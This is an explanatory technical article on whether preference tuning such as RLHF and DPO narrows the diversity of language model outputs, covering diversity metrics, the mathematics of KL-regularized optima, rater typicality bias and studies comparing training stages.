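# Does preference tuning narrow what AI models produce?

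## Preference tuning and how the spread of outputs is measured

Preference tuning is a way of training generative AI models, which produce text, pictures or video on request. People compare outputs and mark the better one, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters favoured. Often a second model, trained on those comparisons, does most of the rating. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude were both trained this way.

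Finished models also tend to give more similar answers than the raw models they were built from when asked the same question many times. Researchers call a severe case "mode collapse", a term taken from an older family of image generators that got stuck producing a few kinds of picture. The milder and more general term, "narrowing", means a fall in the diversity of outputs. Researchers disagree about how much of the narrowing comes from preference tuning and whether anything worth keeping is lost. Both questions depend on how one measures spread, and the common measures can give conflicting results for the same model.

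### From base model to finished model

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) describes this process as a tree in which each fork is the text so far, each branch is a possible next token and each leaf is a finished reply. Multiplying the probabilities along the path to a leaf gives the probability of that reply. A prompt therefore fixes a distribution over all possible replies, and the user sees one draw from it. Image and video models also produce a single draw, using a prompt and some random noise.

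The settings for the draw also affect the spread of outputs. At a temperature of 1, the software draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures make likely tokens even more likely, and at 0 the software always picks the most probable token. Another setting, top-p, excludes unlikely tokens. At a top-p of 0.95, the software draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95 per cent.

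Training shapes the distribution in stages. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developers release a copy of the model after each stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes how it was trained. The first stage produces the base model, which learns only to predict the next token. Olmo 3's base model learned mostly from a collection of 6 trillion tokens. It continues a text in the ways its training data might have continued.

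Everything after that is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example answers. The Think branch of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions that two other AI models had written. SFT can narrow a model by itself. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives the example answer a probability of one.

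Preference tuning comes next and takes one of two main forms. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For a model that summarizes Reddit posts, Kirk and colleagues used about 64,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries. They first trained a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and outputs a single number that is higher for the kind of summary people had picked. The SFT model then generated summaries, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the SFT model to increase its score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The strength of this KL penalty, beta, was 0.05. The newer form, direct preference optimization (DPO), has the same objective but uses no reward model and adjusts the generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Olmo 3 Think went through DPO on about 200,000 pairs.

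Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on whether a number matches the known answer or a program passes its tests. The reward doesn't reflect anyone's preferences, so this is not preference tuning, though it often comes directly afterward.

Because of this ordering, a study that compares a base model with the finished model measures the effect of all of post-training at once. To isolate preference tuning, researchers have to compare the model just before that stage with the same model just after it, as Kirk and colleagues did when they compared RLHF models with the SFT models they had started from.

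### The first observations

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post by a researcher writing as janus, compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always gave nearly the same reply, that there is no one answer, and many of the tokens had a probability above 99 per cent. When the models were asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with a small peak at 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent.

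The original title wrongly named RLHF as the cause. Eleven days later, janus posted a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, because text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. According to OpenAI's index of its models, which a commenter relayed, it was trained with SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Human judgment was therefore used to filter what the model imitated.

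OpenAI did use RLHF for the next model in the series, text-davinci-003. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* (2023) repeated the random-number test on that model and found that its answers no longer clustered on 97. Across several prompts, it found no consistent ranking of base, SFT and RLHF models. A few prompts on one family of models are weak evidence either way. The original comparison was also flawed, because davinci was not the base model for text-davinci-002. One commenter was unpersuaded, having found the poems of text-davinci-003 far more alike than those of its predecessor. The commenter suggested that the test measured the wrong quantity, since a model may have many ways to word each line and still produce the same poem.

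Around the same time, ChatGPT became known for its small stock of jokes. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked it for a joke a thousand times, in ten different wordings and always in a new conversation. More than 90 per cent of the 1,008 jokes they collected were versions of the same 25. The scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field came up 140 times, and the four most common jokes made up about half the total. All 25 were existing jokes that can be found with an ordinary web search. Jentzsch and Kersting did not compare ChatGPT with a base model, so their results show how narrow the finished product's jokes were but do not establish the cause.

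### What "the space of behaviours" can mean

People who say that tuning shrinks what a model can do may have any of three things in mind.

The strictest measure is the support, the set of outputs with any probability above zero. Standard language models give every token some probability, so the support includes every possible text, both before and after tuning, unless a setting like top-p cuts some off. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports a similar pattern, in which one token was nearly certain and most of the runners-up were still sensible words with probabilities close to zero. Outputs that remain possible may still rarely appear. An answer with a probability of 1 per cent takes 69 draws to have an even chance of appearing at least once, and an answer at one in a million takes nearly 700,000.

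Another thing to measure is the range of outputs that appear at default settings, when a plain prompt gives no hint of what the user wants. The joke count measured this range, which is also what most users see.

The last is what a model can still produce when prompted for it. When asked for a joke about cats or machine learning, ChatGPT went beyond its usual 25 jokes, though most of the results were weaker as jokes. Similarly, text-davinci-002, which strongly favored 97 in conversation, produced a fairly even spread of numbers when the prompt imitated a session in the programming language Python. Dierking and colleagues build their work on this distinction between what a model produces by default and what it can produce when prompted. In their example, an assistant suggests a recipe with animal products by default. That is harmless if the assistant switches on learning that the user is vegan,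 but a real defect if it cannot. They call this ability to switch steerability. Neither varied defaults nor steerability implies the other, so counting default answers doesn't show whether the missing ones would return with one more sentence in the prompt or are practically gone.

Measured diversity also depends on which outputs are compared. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 replies to each of 500 prompts and computed diversity in two ways. Within-prompt diversity is the variety among the 16 replies to one prompt, averaged over all the prompts. Across-prompt diversity is the variety among a set of replies made up of one reply to each prompt. A model can score high on one measure and low on the other. For example, a model that always gives the same correct answer to a given factual question has no within-prompt diversity but a great deal across prompts. *Mysteries of mode collapse* relays an anecdote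 of the opposite kind from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Staff there had accidentally over-trained a model against a reward for positive sentiment, and every story it began ended up describing a wedding party, though the stories may have differed a good deal in how they got there.

### Entropy and the effective number

The basic measure of spread is Shannon entropy. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Because entropy is hard to interpret on its own, ecologists who count species take its exponential. The result, called the effective number, is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy.

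Suppose a model has four possible answers to a question, each with a probability of 0.25. The entropy is log 4, about 1.39 with natural logarithms, and the effective number is 4. If tuning moves the probabilities to 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy drops to about 0.59 and the effective number to about 1.8. All four answers remain possible, so the support is unchanged. But the chance that a particular one of the rarer answers never appears in 16 replies rises from 1 per cent to 44 per cent.

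Entropy depends on what counts as a separate option, and it does not measure how different the options are. Four paraphrases of one opinion have the same entropy as four opposed opinions. Entropy is also hard to calculate for whole texts, because nobody can list all possible replies with their probabilities. Researchers can instead work token by token along sampled texts, which yields quantities such as the branching factor and the canopy entropy of Cheng and colleagues, or they can draw a batch of finished outputs and compare them with each other. The two approaches can disagree, which was the commenter's point about the poems. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, by the research group EleutherAI, distinguishes the diversity of token predictions from the diversity of finished outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

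### Comparing finished outputs

The simplest measure is n-gram diversity, the number of different n-grams in a batch of outputs divided by the total number. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. "The cat sat and the cat slept" contains six two-word runs, five of them different, so it scores 0.83. The score is easy to compute, but it measures only variety in wording, called surface diversity. It can rise even as outputs become more similar in meaning. On a story-writing task studied by Karouzos and colleagues, a length-adjusted version of the score rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. That comparison covers all of post-training, not just preference tuning.

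To compare texts by meaning, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. Pairwise embedding distance is the average distance between these lists over all pairs of texts in the batch, usually calculated as one minus the cosine similarity. Kirk and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues use this measure, and much of the evidence on narrowing depends on it.

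*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) shows that the average distance between outputs saturates, so it hardly changes when already varied outputs become more varied. Suppose a large batch divides evenly into m groups, with identical outputs within each group and nothing in common between groups. The average distance is then 1 − 1/m. Going from two groups to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from eight to sixteen raises it only from 0.875 to about 0.94.

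Their alternative, the Vendi score, is again an effective number. It is computed for n outputs by filling an n-by-n table with the similarity of every pair, from 0 to 1, and dividing every entry by n. The eigenvalues of the resulting table are never negative and sum to one, so they can be treated as probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy. It equals n when the outputs have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75. In the example of the four equally likely answers, if two are the same reply in different words, plain entropy still gives an effective number of four, but the Vendi score of a large batch is about 2.8. Karouzos and colleagues report scores of roughly 3.4 for the Olmo 3 base model and roughly 1.8 for the finished models, out of a possible 16. This drop is easier to picture than a change in average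 cosine distance.

Neither measure accounts for quality. A batch of unrelated nonsense would score very well, and Friedman and Dieng advise pairing their score with a separate measure of output quality. Both measures also depend on what the embedding model picks up. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied one thing at a time (the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how unrelated the topics were) and checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. Mean pairwise distance did poorly enough that they recommend against using it. The Vendi score did better, with an average rank correlation of 0.77, and graph entropy did best, at 0.88. Some results changed with a different embedding model. Pairwise distance was weak at detecting both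 the number of topics and their balance under one model, but reasonable at both under another.

That is a fair reason to be cautious about small differences between studies. It casts less doubt on large differences, and results from a test on 10,000 single sentences may not apply to batches of 16 full-length answers.

For tasks with checkable answers, researchers also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and researchers average this over tasks. In practice, they draw n attempts, count the correct ones, and compute the chance that a random k of the n would include at least one success. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) recommends this method because plugging an estimated p into the formula gives figures that are consistently too low.

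*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) uses two hypothetical models to show what pass@k detects. One has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while the other always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both score 0.5 with one attempt, but with ten the first scores above 0.999 and the second still scores 0.5. A rise in pass@k with more attempts therefore reflects useful variation among them, whereas embedding distance doesn't show whether variation is useful.

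If a model has any chance of solving a task, even by lucky guessing, its pass@k approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. On one set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, Dragoi and colleagues found that a model with no further training on the task reached a perfect score when given 8,192 attempts. Even uniform guessing among 30 answers would succeed about 97 per cent of the time within 100 tries. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons, and Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting the share of tasks that a model solves at or above a stated success rate. *LUMOS* (2026) notes that pass@k also doesn't measure whether the successes differ, so one correct proof found a hundred times counts the same as a hundred different proofs.

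### Output length

Output length distorts most of these measures, and post-training changes it. According to Cheng and colleagues, tuned models often write longer replies than base models because raters tend to favour longer answers. But reinforcement learning shortened the stories in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026).

Text length affects n-gram diversity more than it affects the other measures. A longer text has to reuse common words, so its share of new n-grams falls regardless of topic. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) scored 500 news articles on a scale that runs up to 4. The full articles, at about 450 words each, scored 2.64, while their first three sentences scored 3.04 because they were shorter. Comparing a terse base model with a wordy tuned one without adjusting for length could therefore show narrowing where there is none.

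A common correction for text length, the expectation-adjusted score, divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected in a random draw of the same length. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives the formula, which assumes that every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. This is far from true of real text, and the correction is slight in small batches. For 3,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the expected number of different tokens is about 2,860, which changes the score by about 5 per cent. A cruder method is to cut every text to the length of the shortest. This makes the scores comparable, but it discards the rest of each text, and the scores have to be recalculated whenever a shorter source is added.

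Embedding measures can also miss differences between long answers, because the embedding model compresses a long answer into the same few hundred numbers as a short one, often by averaging. The total entropy of a text, by contrast, tends to grow with every token, while the average per token need not. A tuned model can therefore have less entropy per token than its base model but more per reply, if its replies are longer.

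The story-writing study dealt with the problem during training by penalizing outputs that strayed from the original model's average length. It also acknowledges that variation in length can be a form of diversity, sometimes a desirable one. Length controls are designed to remove this variety, such as when a model answers some requests in a line and others in a page.

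## Why optimizing for preferred answers concentrates probability

Preference tuning can reduce variety even if the reward model is accurate and training works perfectly, because a model often scores highest on the training objective when it concentrates probability on a few answers. Imperfect training and biased preference data can narrow the outputs further.

### Reward without a penalty

For a given prompt, a model gives reply y with probability p(y), and that reply earns reward r(y). The expected reward is Σ p(y) r(y), the average of the rewards weighted by the replies' probabilities. This average can't exceed the largest reward, so the model maximizes it by always giving the highest-scoring reply.

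Suppose two replies have rewards of 0.90 and 0.89. A model that gives them equally often averages 0.895, while a model that always gives the first averages 0.90. Expected reward has no term that offsets this small gain. It is linear in the probabilities, so each percentage point moved from the second reply to the first adds the same amount, however many have already moved. If two replies tie for the highest reward, every way of dividing the probability between them scores the same, including giving it all to one.

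### The optimum with a KL penalty

The KL penalty changes this by charging the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model just before preference tuning. With q(y) for the reference model's probability, the full objective is

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The second sum is the KL divergence between the two models. It is zero when both models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as the tuned model gives more probability to replies that the reference model rarely produces.

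A little algebra yields the best possible p. Taking −β outside both sums turns the objective into

−β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / (q(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The terms q(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to one, but dividing them by their total, Z, makes them a proper distribution:

p\*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between p and p\*. Z does not depend on p, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The objective is therefore highest when p equals p\*.

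Z is hard to compute, but it cancels when we compare two replies, a and b:

p\*(a) / p\*(b) = [q(a) / q(b)] × exp[(r(a) − r(b)) / β]

The odds of one reply over another therefore grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. The table shows this effect for two replies that each start with a probability of 0.5.

| Reward gap | Beta | Odds after tuning | Probabilities | Effective number |
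|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 1.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 148 to 1 | 0.993 and 0.007 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.1 | about 22,000 to 1 | 0.99995 and 0.00005 | 1.0005 |

How much a given beta restrains the model depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta, so two studies with the same beta may push their models toward preferred answers much harder in one than in the other.

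When two replies have the same reward, the exponential equals one and their relative odds are the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives one good answer 60 per cent of the time, a second good answer 1 per cent of the time and bad answers 39 per cent of the time. With rewards of 1 for good and 0 for bad and a beta of 0.1, the optimum gives the common good answer about 98.4 per cent of the time and the rare one about 1.6 per cent. Bad answers almost disappear, which improves quality, but the common good answer is still sixty times as likely as the rare one. Lowering beta further does not change that ratio.

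### Whether the form of the penalty is to blame

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) use these ratios to conclude that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, and that better algorithms or more computing power would only find it more reliably. One of their examples uses a beta of 0.001, which they describe as common. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward reply more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

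The optimum can also be more varied than the reference model, if the rarer reply is better by the right amount. In another of their examples, the common reply has a reward of 0.75 and the rare one a reward of 1, and the reference model gives the common one about 6.7 times as often. The two are equally likely at a beta of about 0.13. At 0.15 the common reply is still more likely. The better reply is nearly twice as likely as the common one at 0.10, and about ten billion times as likely at 0.01. Lowering beta therefore shifts probability from the most common replies to the highest-scoring ones, and only a narrow range of settings leaves both with a substantial share.

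Many researchers instead attribute the narrowing to the form of KL divergence used in training. KL divergence is not symmetric, so it matters which model comes first. In the usual view, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the forward form penalizes a model for missing anything the target distribution covers, while the reverse form penalizes it only where it places probability. A model trained with the reverse form can therefore settle on one cluster of likely outputs, called a mode, and ignore the others. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that RLHF and DPO both use the reverse form. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that work on RL with verifiable rewards has overlooked alternatives to the reverse form.

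According to GX-Chen and colleagues, this intuition applies to models that are too simple to fit their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two humps. A flexible model can match both humps under either form. They also derive the optimum for a forward KL penalty as β q(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Replies with equal rewards again keep their reference odds, so switching to the forward form would not raise the odds of a rare answer relative to an equally rewarded common one.

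The choice of penalty still matters when rewards are unequal. If two replies start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 1 and beta is 0.1, the forward penalty gives them probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. That ratio is about 20 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 under the reverse penalty.

### What training runs do

An optimum is where training would end up if it ran perfectly and for long enough. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained real models, and their results differ from the formula in both directions.

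In one experiment, researchers asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, for a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, and anything else earned 0. They trained the model with several values of beta and several random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. This was RL with verifiable rewards, not preference tuning, but the same formula applies. The formula doesn't predict such a complete collapse, because both answers earned the same reward and the optimum would have kept the original odds between them.

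The other experiment was closer to preference tuning and narrowed the model much less. The researchers trained a chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, on real user requests, with a reward model scoring the replies. One of the standard algorithms they used was GRPO, which samples several replies to each prompt and scores each against the group's average. With GRPO, semantic diversity on a set of creative prompts fell from 0.220 to 0.193. The estimated number of distinct answers among ten replies went from 4.01 to 3.96, a change well within the margin of error, and n-gram diversity rose. This comparison isolates the effect of training on the reward.

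Even if the optimum concentrates probability on a few answers, the trained model may not, because training may stop far short of that optimum. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that collapse depends on the model and the dataset, and that some models' outputs vary more than the distribution they should match.

### How common outcomes pull ahead

The complete collapse in the 1-or-2 experiment needs another explanation. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) offers one by looking at outcomes instead of exact texts. Many chains of reasoning can end in the same answer, so if the reward depends only on the answer, the relevant probability is the total over all the texts that lead to it.

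Their main result describes how the odds between two outcomes, i and j, change during idealized training on expected reward:

rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

Here a is the advantage, the outcome's reward minus the model's current average reward. The probabilities appear on the right-hand side because the model learns from its own samples, so an outcome that comes up more often gets more updates.

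Suppose one correct answer has a probability of 0.3, another has 0.1, and wrong answers together have 0.6. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the average reward is 0.4, and both correct answers have an advantage of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The average update toward each answer is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the common answer and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the rare one. The common answer therefore gains more probability, although the two are equally good, and then receives an even larger share of later updates.

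Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which two end points carry the same reward. Thirty-five paths lead to one end point and seven to the other. A model trained using GRPO, with a bonus for varied choices, reached both end points early in training. By the end, nearly all its attempts went to the one with more paths. In language, an answer that can be worded in many ways might have a similar advantage.

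They claim that collapse is inevitable under expected reward, even when rewards are equal, but their equation supports a weaker claim. If every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. If some outcomes are wrong, the advantage of the correct ones shrinks as the wrong ones become less likely, so the updates get smaller over time. The equation also leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards the reference probabilities. That pull is weak when beta is small, which would fit the result of the 1-or-2 experiment.

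The proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the share of the sampled group that reached the same outcome. This doubles the reward for an outcome that makes up half the group and multiplies it by ten for one that makes up a tenth. The scaling cancels the advantage of being common, and in the idealized setting each outcome ends up with a probability proportional to its reward.

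Researchers tested the method by training a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on three kinds of puzzle for which they could list every valid answer. The table shows the share of those answers that appeared in samples from the trained models.

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Working out which variables affect which | 16% | 44% |
| Rebuilding a 3D structure from its top view | 32% | 90% |
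| Finding a logical rule that fits the data | 10% | 61% |

These differences between the two ways of training are large, but they don't show how many answers the model could find before training. The method's result on the first puzzle ranged from 18 to 44 per cent, depending on the settings for group size and the cap on scaling. The method also requires a way to tell when two outputs have the same outcome, which is easy for a puzzle and much harder for a poem.

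### Why full support is not enough

One objection is that p\* still gives some probability to every reply the reference model could give, because the factor exp(r(y)/β) is always above zero. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, make this argument about their own system, in which one model writes faulty steps in mathematical solutions and another learns to catch them. They derive the same optimum and conclude that a model trained with the penalty cannot collapse.

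The optimum does not collapse in the sense of making some outputs impossible, but a possible reply may still almost never appear. At odds of 22,000 to 1, a user would need about 15,000 draws for an even chance of seeing the rarer reply once. In the earlier example, where one good answer had a probability of 98.4 per cent and the other 1.6 per cent, sampling with a top-p of 0.95 would never produce the second if each answer were a single token.

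Real training also only approximates p\*, and the objective only weakly penalizes leaving parts of it out. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on tuning image generators, points out that an output to which the model assigns zero probability adds nothing to the reverse KL divergence, even if the target gives it plenty of weight. The omission increases the divergence only indirectly, because the model then puts too much probability on other outputs.

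*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, calculates that indirect penalty for a target made up of separate clusters. A model that reproduces one cluster perfectly and drops the others has a divergence of −log w, where w is that cluster's share of the target. If w is 0.9, the divergence is about 0.105. The tuning objective multiplies this by beta, so at a beta of 0.1, dropping a tenth of the target lowers the objective by only about 0.01. Dropping half lowers it by about 0.07, or by 0.0007 at a beta of 0.001. A perfect optimizer would still recover these losses, but noisy rewards and a limited number of training steps make them easy to miss. Outputs the model never samples also contribute nothing to its updates, so training is unlikely to bring them back.

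The effect can build up over several rounds. If developers tune a model and then use the result as the reference model for a second round with the same rewards, the exponentials multiply, so two rounds at a beta of 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at 0.05. Every reply the original model could produce remains possible, but the rarer ones become less likely with each round.

### DPO in theory and in training

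DPO starts from the same optimum. Rearranging the formula for p\* expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

r(y) = β log [p\*(y) / q(y)] + β log Z

DPO combines this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons that most RLHF reward models also use. It gives the chance that a rater prefers reply a to reply b as σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels the term with Z, so the language model can act as its own reward model. DPO adjusts it until its probabilities predict the raters' choices as well as possible. With enough comparisons to cover every reply, and a model flexible enough to fit them all, DPO would arrive at the same p\* as RLHF and have the same tendency to concentrate probability.

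Actual training departs from this in two ways. The first is that a typical dataset contains each pair only once, with one reply marked as better, so the loss treats that reply as preferred 100 per cent of the time. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two replies widens, however wide it gets. Beta affects how quickly the loss falls but doesn't limit the gap. In practice, developers limit it by stopping training after a certain number of steps.

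The other departure is that DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and the rejected reply, measured relative to the reference model, so it can improve even when the preferred reply becomes less likely. Suppose both replies start at a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.001. The preferred reply is now half as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one is a hundredth as likely. At a beta of 0.1, the predicted chance that a rater picks the preferred reply rises from 50 to about 60 per cent, which improves the loss.

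Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It can easily happen when the two replies share much of their wording, because lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other too. In the example, nearly 15 percentage points of probability have moved to replies that no rater compared. Whether this widens or narrows the outputs depends on where that probability goes. If it gathers on a few replies, the outputs narrow toward replies that no rater chose.

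Some researchers want DPO to concentrate probability more than it does. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* replaces DPO's reverse KL term with one intended to be more mode-seeking, on the grounds that mode-seeking training often performs better.

### Raters' taste for typical text

The formulas above take the rewards as given, but the rewards come from people's judgments, which may themselves favour common answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters systematically prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They cite psychological findings that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

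To measure the bias, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They measured how typical each response was by its average log-probability per token under a base model, then tested whether the more typical response in each pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

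More typical responses were more likely to be preferred. The strength of this effect, alpha, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Increasing the difference in typicality from one standard deviation below average to one above raised a response's chance of being preferred by 17 to 19 percentage points. An analysis of all 28,283 pairs, which adjusted for differences in correctness, gave lower alphas of 0.46 and 0.49.

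A second test covered four preference datasets and five smaller base models. The base models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in about 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50. GPT-4 supplied the judgments for one of the datasets, so the results don't reflect only human taste. They are also weaker evidence than the HelpSteer test, because an answer's quality may itself make it more probable. The HelpSteer test partly addresses this by matching answers on correctness, but two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or organization, so alpha may partly measure a reasonable preference for better writing.

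*Verbalized Sampling* then adds the bias to the reward. If u(y) is the true usefulness of a reply, the reward becomes r(y) = u(y) + α log q(y). Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

p\*(y) ∝ q(y) exp(u(y)/β) exp[(α/β) log q(y)] = q(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(u(y)/β)

The bias raises the reference odds between equally useful replies to the power 1 + α/β; without it, those odds would stay the same. For example, suppose α/β is 5, so the power is 6, and two equally useful replies have reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Their odds start at 1.5 to 1 and rise to 1.5⁶, or about 11.4 to 1, which gives probabilities of about 0.92 and 0.08. Because the bias acts as a tiebreaker, it matters most for requests like jokes and stories, where many replies are about equally good.

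The data support the direction of the effect, but they don't support a power of 6 or 7 for full-length replies. The measured values of alpha seem to imply a power of this size, since 0.57 divided by a beta of 0.1 is 5.7, but the researchers measured alpha on averages per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. If two replies of 100 tokens each have average log-probabilities that differ by 0.1, their total log-probabilities differ by 10. The measured bias adds 0.057 to the reward of the more typical reply, which multiplies its odds by about 1.8 at a beta of 0.1. The formula, with the same alpha and beta, would multiply them by e⁵⁷.

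More data would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that even a perfect estimate of raters' preferences can retain the bias, because those preferences include one for conventional answers. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose prompting the model for several answers with their probabilities, which requires no change to training.

### One reward for people who disagree

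Raters also differ from each other, and a single reward turns a modest majority into a much larger one. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer reply a and 40 per cent prefer reply b. A Bradley–Terry reward model fits this split by setting the reward gap to log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference model gives both replies equally often, the optimum has odds of

exp(0.41/β) = (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

At a beta of 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the model gives the two replies in the same proportions as the raters prefer them. At a beta of 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the reply that 40 per cent of raters preferred appears less than 2 per cent of the time. At the same beta, a 75 to 25 split gives odds of about 59,000 to 1. DPO has the same optimum if its data contain many judgments of the same pair in these proportions.

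The reward model in this example predicts exactly how often raters will choose each reply, so more comparisons would only measure the 60 per cent more precisely. The loss of diversity comes from using one number to represent both groups and then maximizing it with a small beta. *Verbalized Sampling* cites earlier work that also attributes collapse to using a single reward model for diverse preferences and to an optimization process that favours the majority.

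Whether this amplification is harmful depends on why the raters disagreed. If a is correct and 40 per cent of raters missed an error in b, amplifying the majority's preference makes the model reliably give the correct answer. But it removes jokes that 40 per cent of people preferred if a and b are two styles of humour. The comparisons alone can't distinguish these cases, because both produce the same 60 to 40 split.

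## At which stage of training language models lose diversity

The theory predicts that preference tuning narrows a model's outputs, but not by how much, and it leaves out SFT. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF and found a large loss of diversity at that stage. In 2026, Karouzos and colleagues followed a newer family of models through more stages and found that the largest loss can come earlier, at SFT.

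### SFT against RLHF

Kirk and colleagues built their Reddit summarizer from LLaMA 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. They measured diversity in wording and meaning, as well as what they call logical diversity. They used a separate model to classify whether sentences from two replies imply or contradict each other, and counted more contradictions as more diversity.

The RLHF model's 16 summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. Logical diversity hardly differed. The researchers then repeated the experiment on five sizes of OPT, an older family of language models. The table shows their semantic diversity within and across prompts.

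| OPT model size | Within prompts, SFT | Within prompts, RLHF | Across prompts, SFT | Across prompts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 350 million | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

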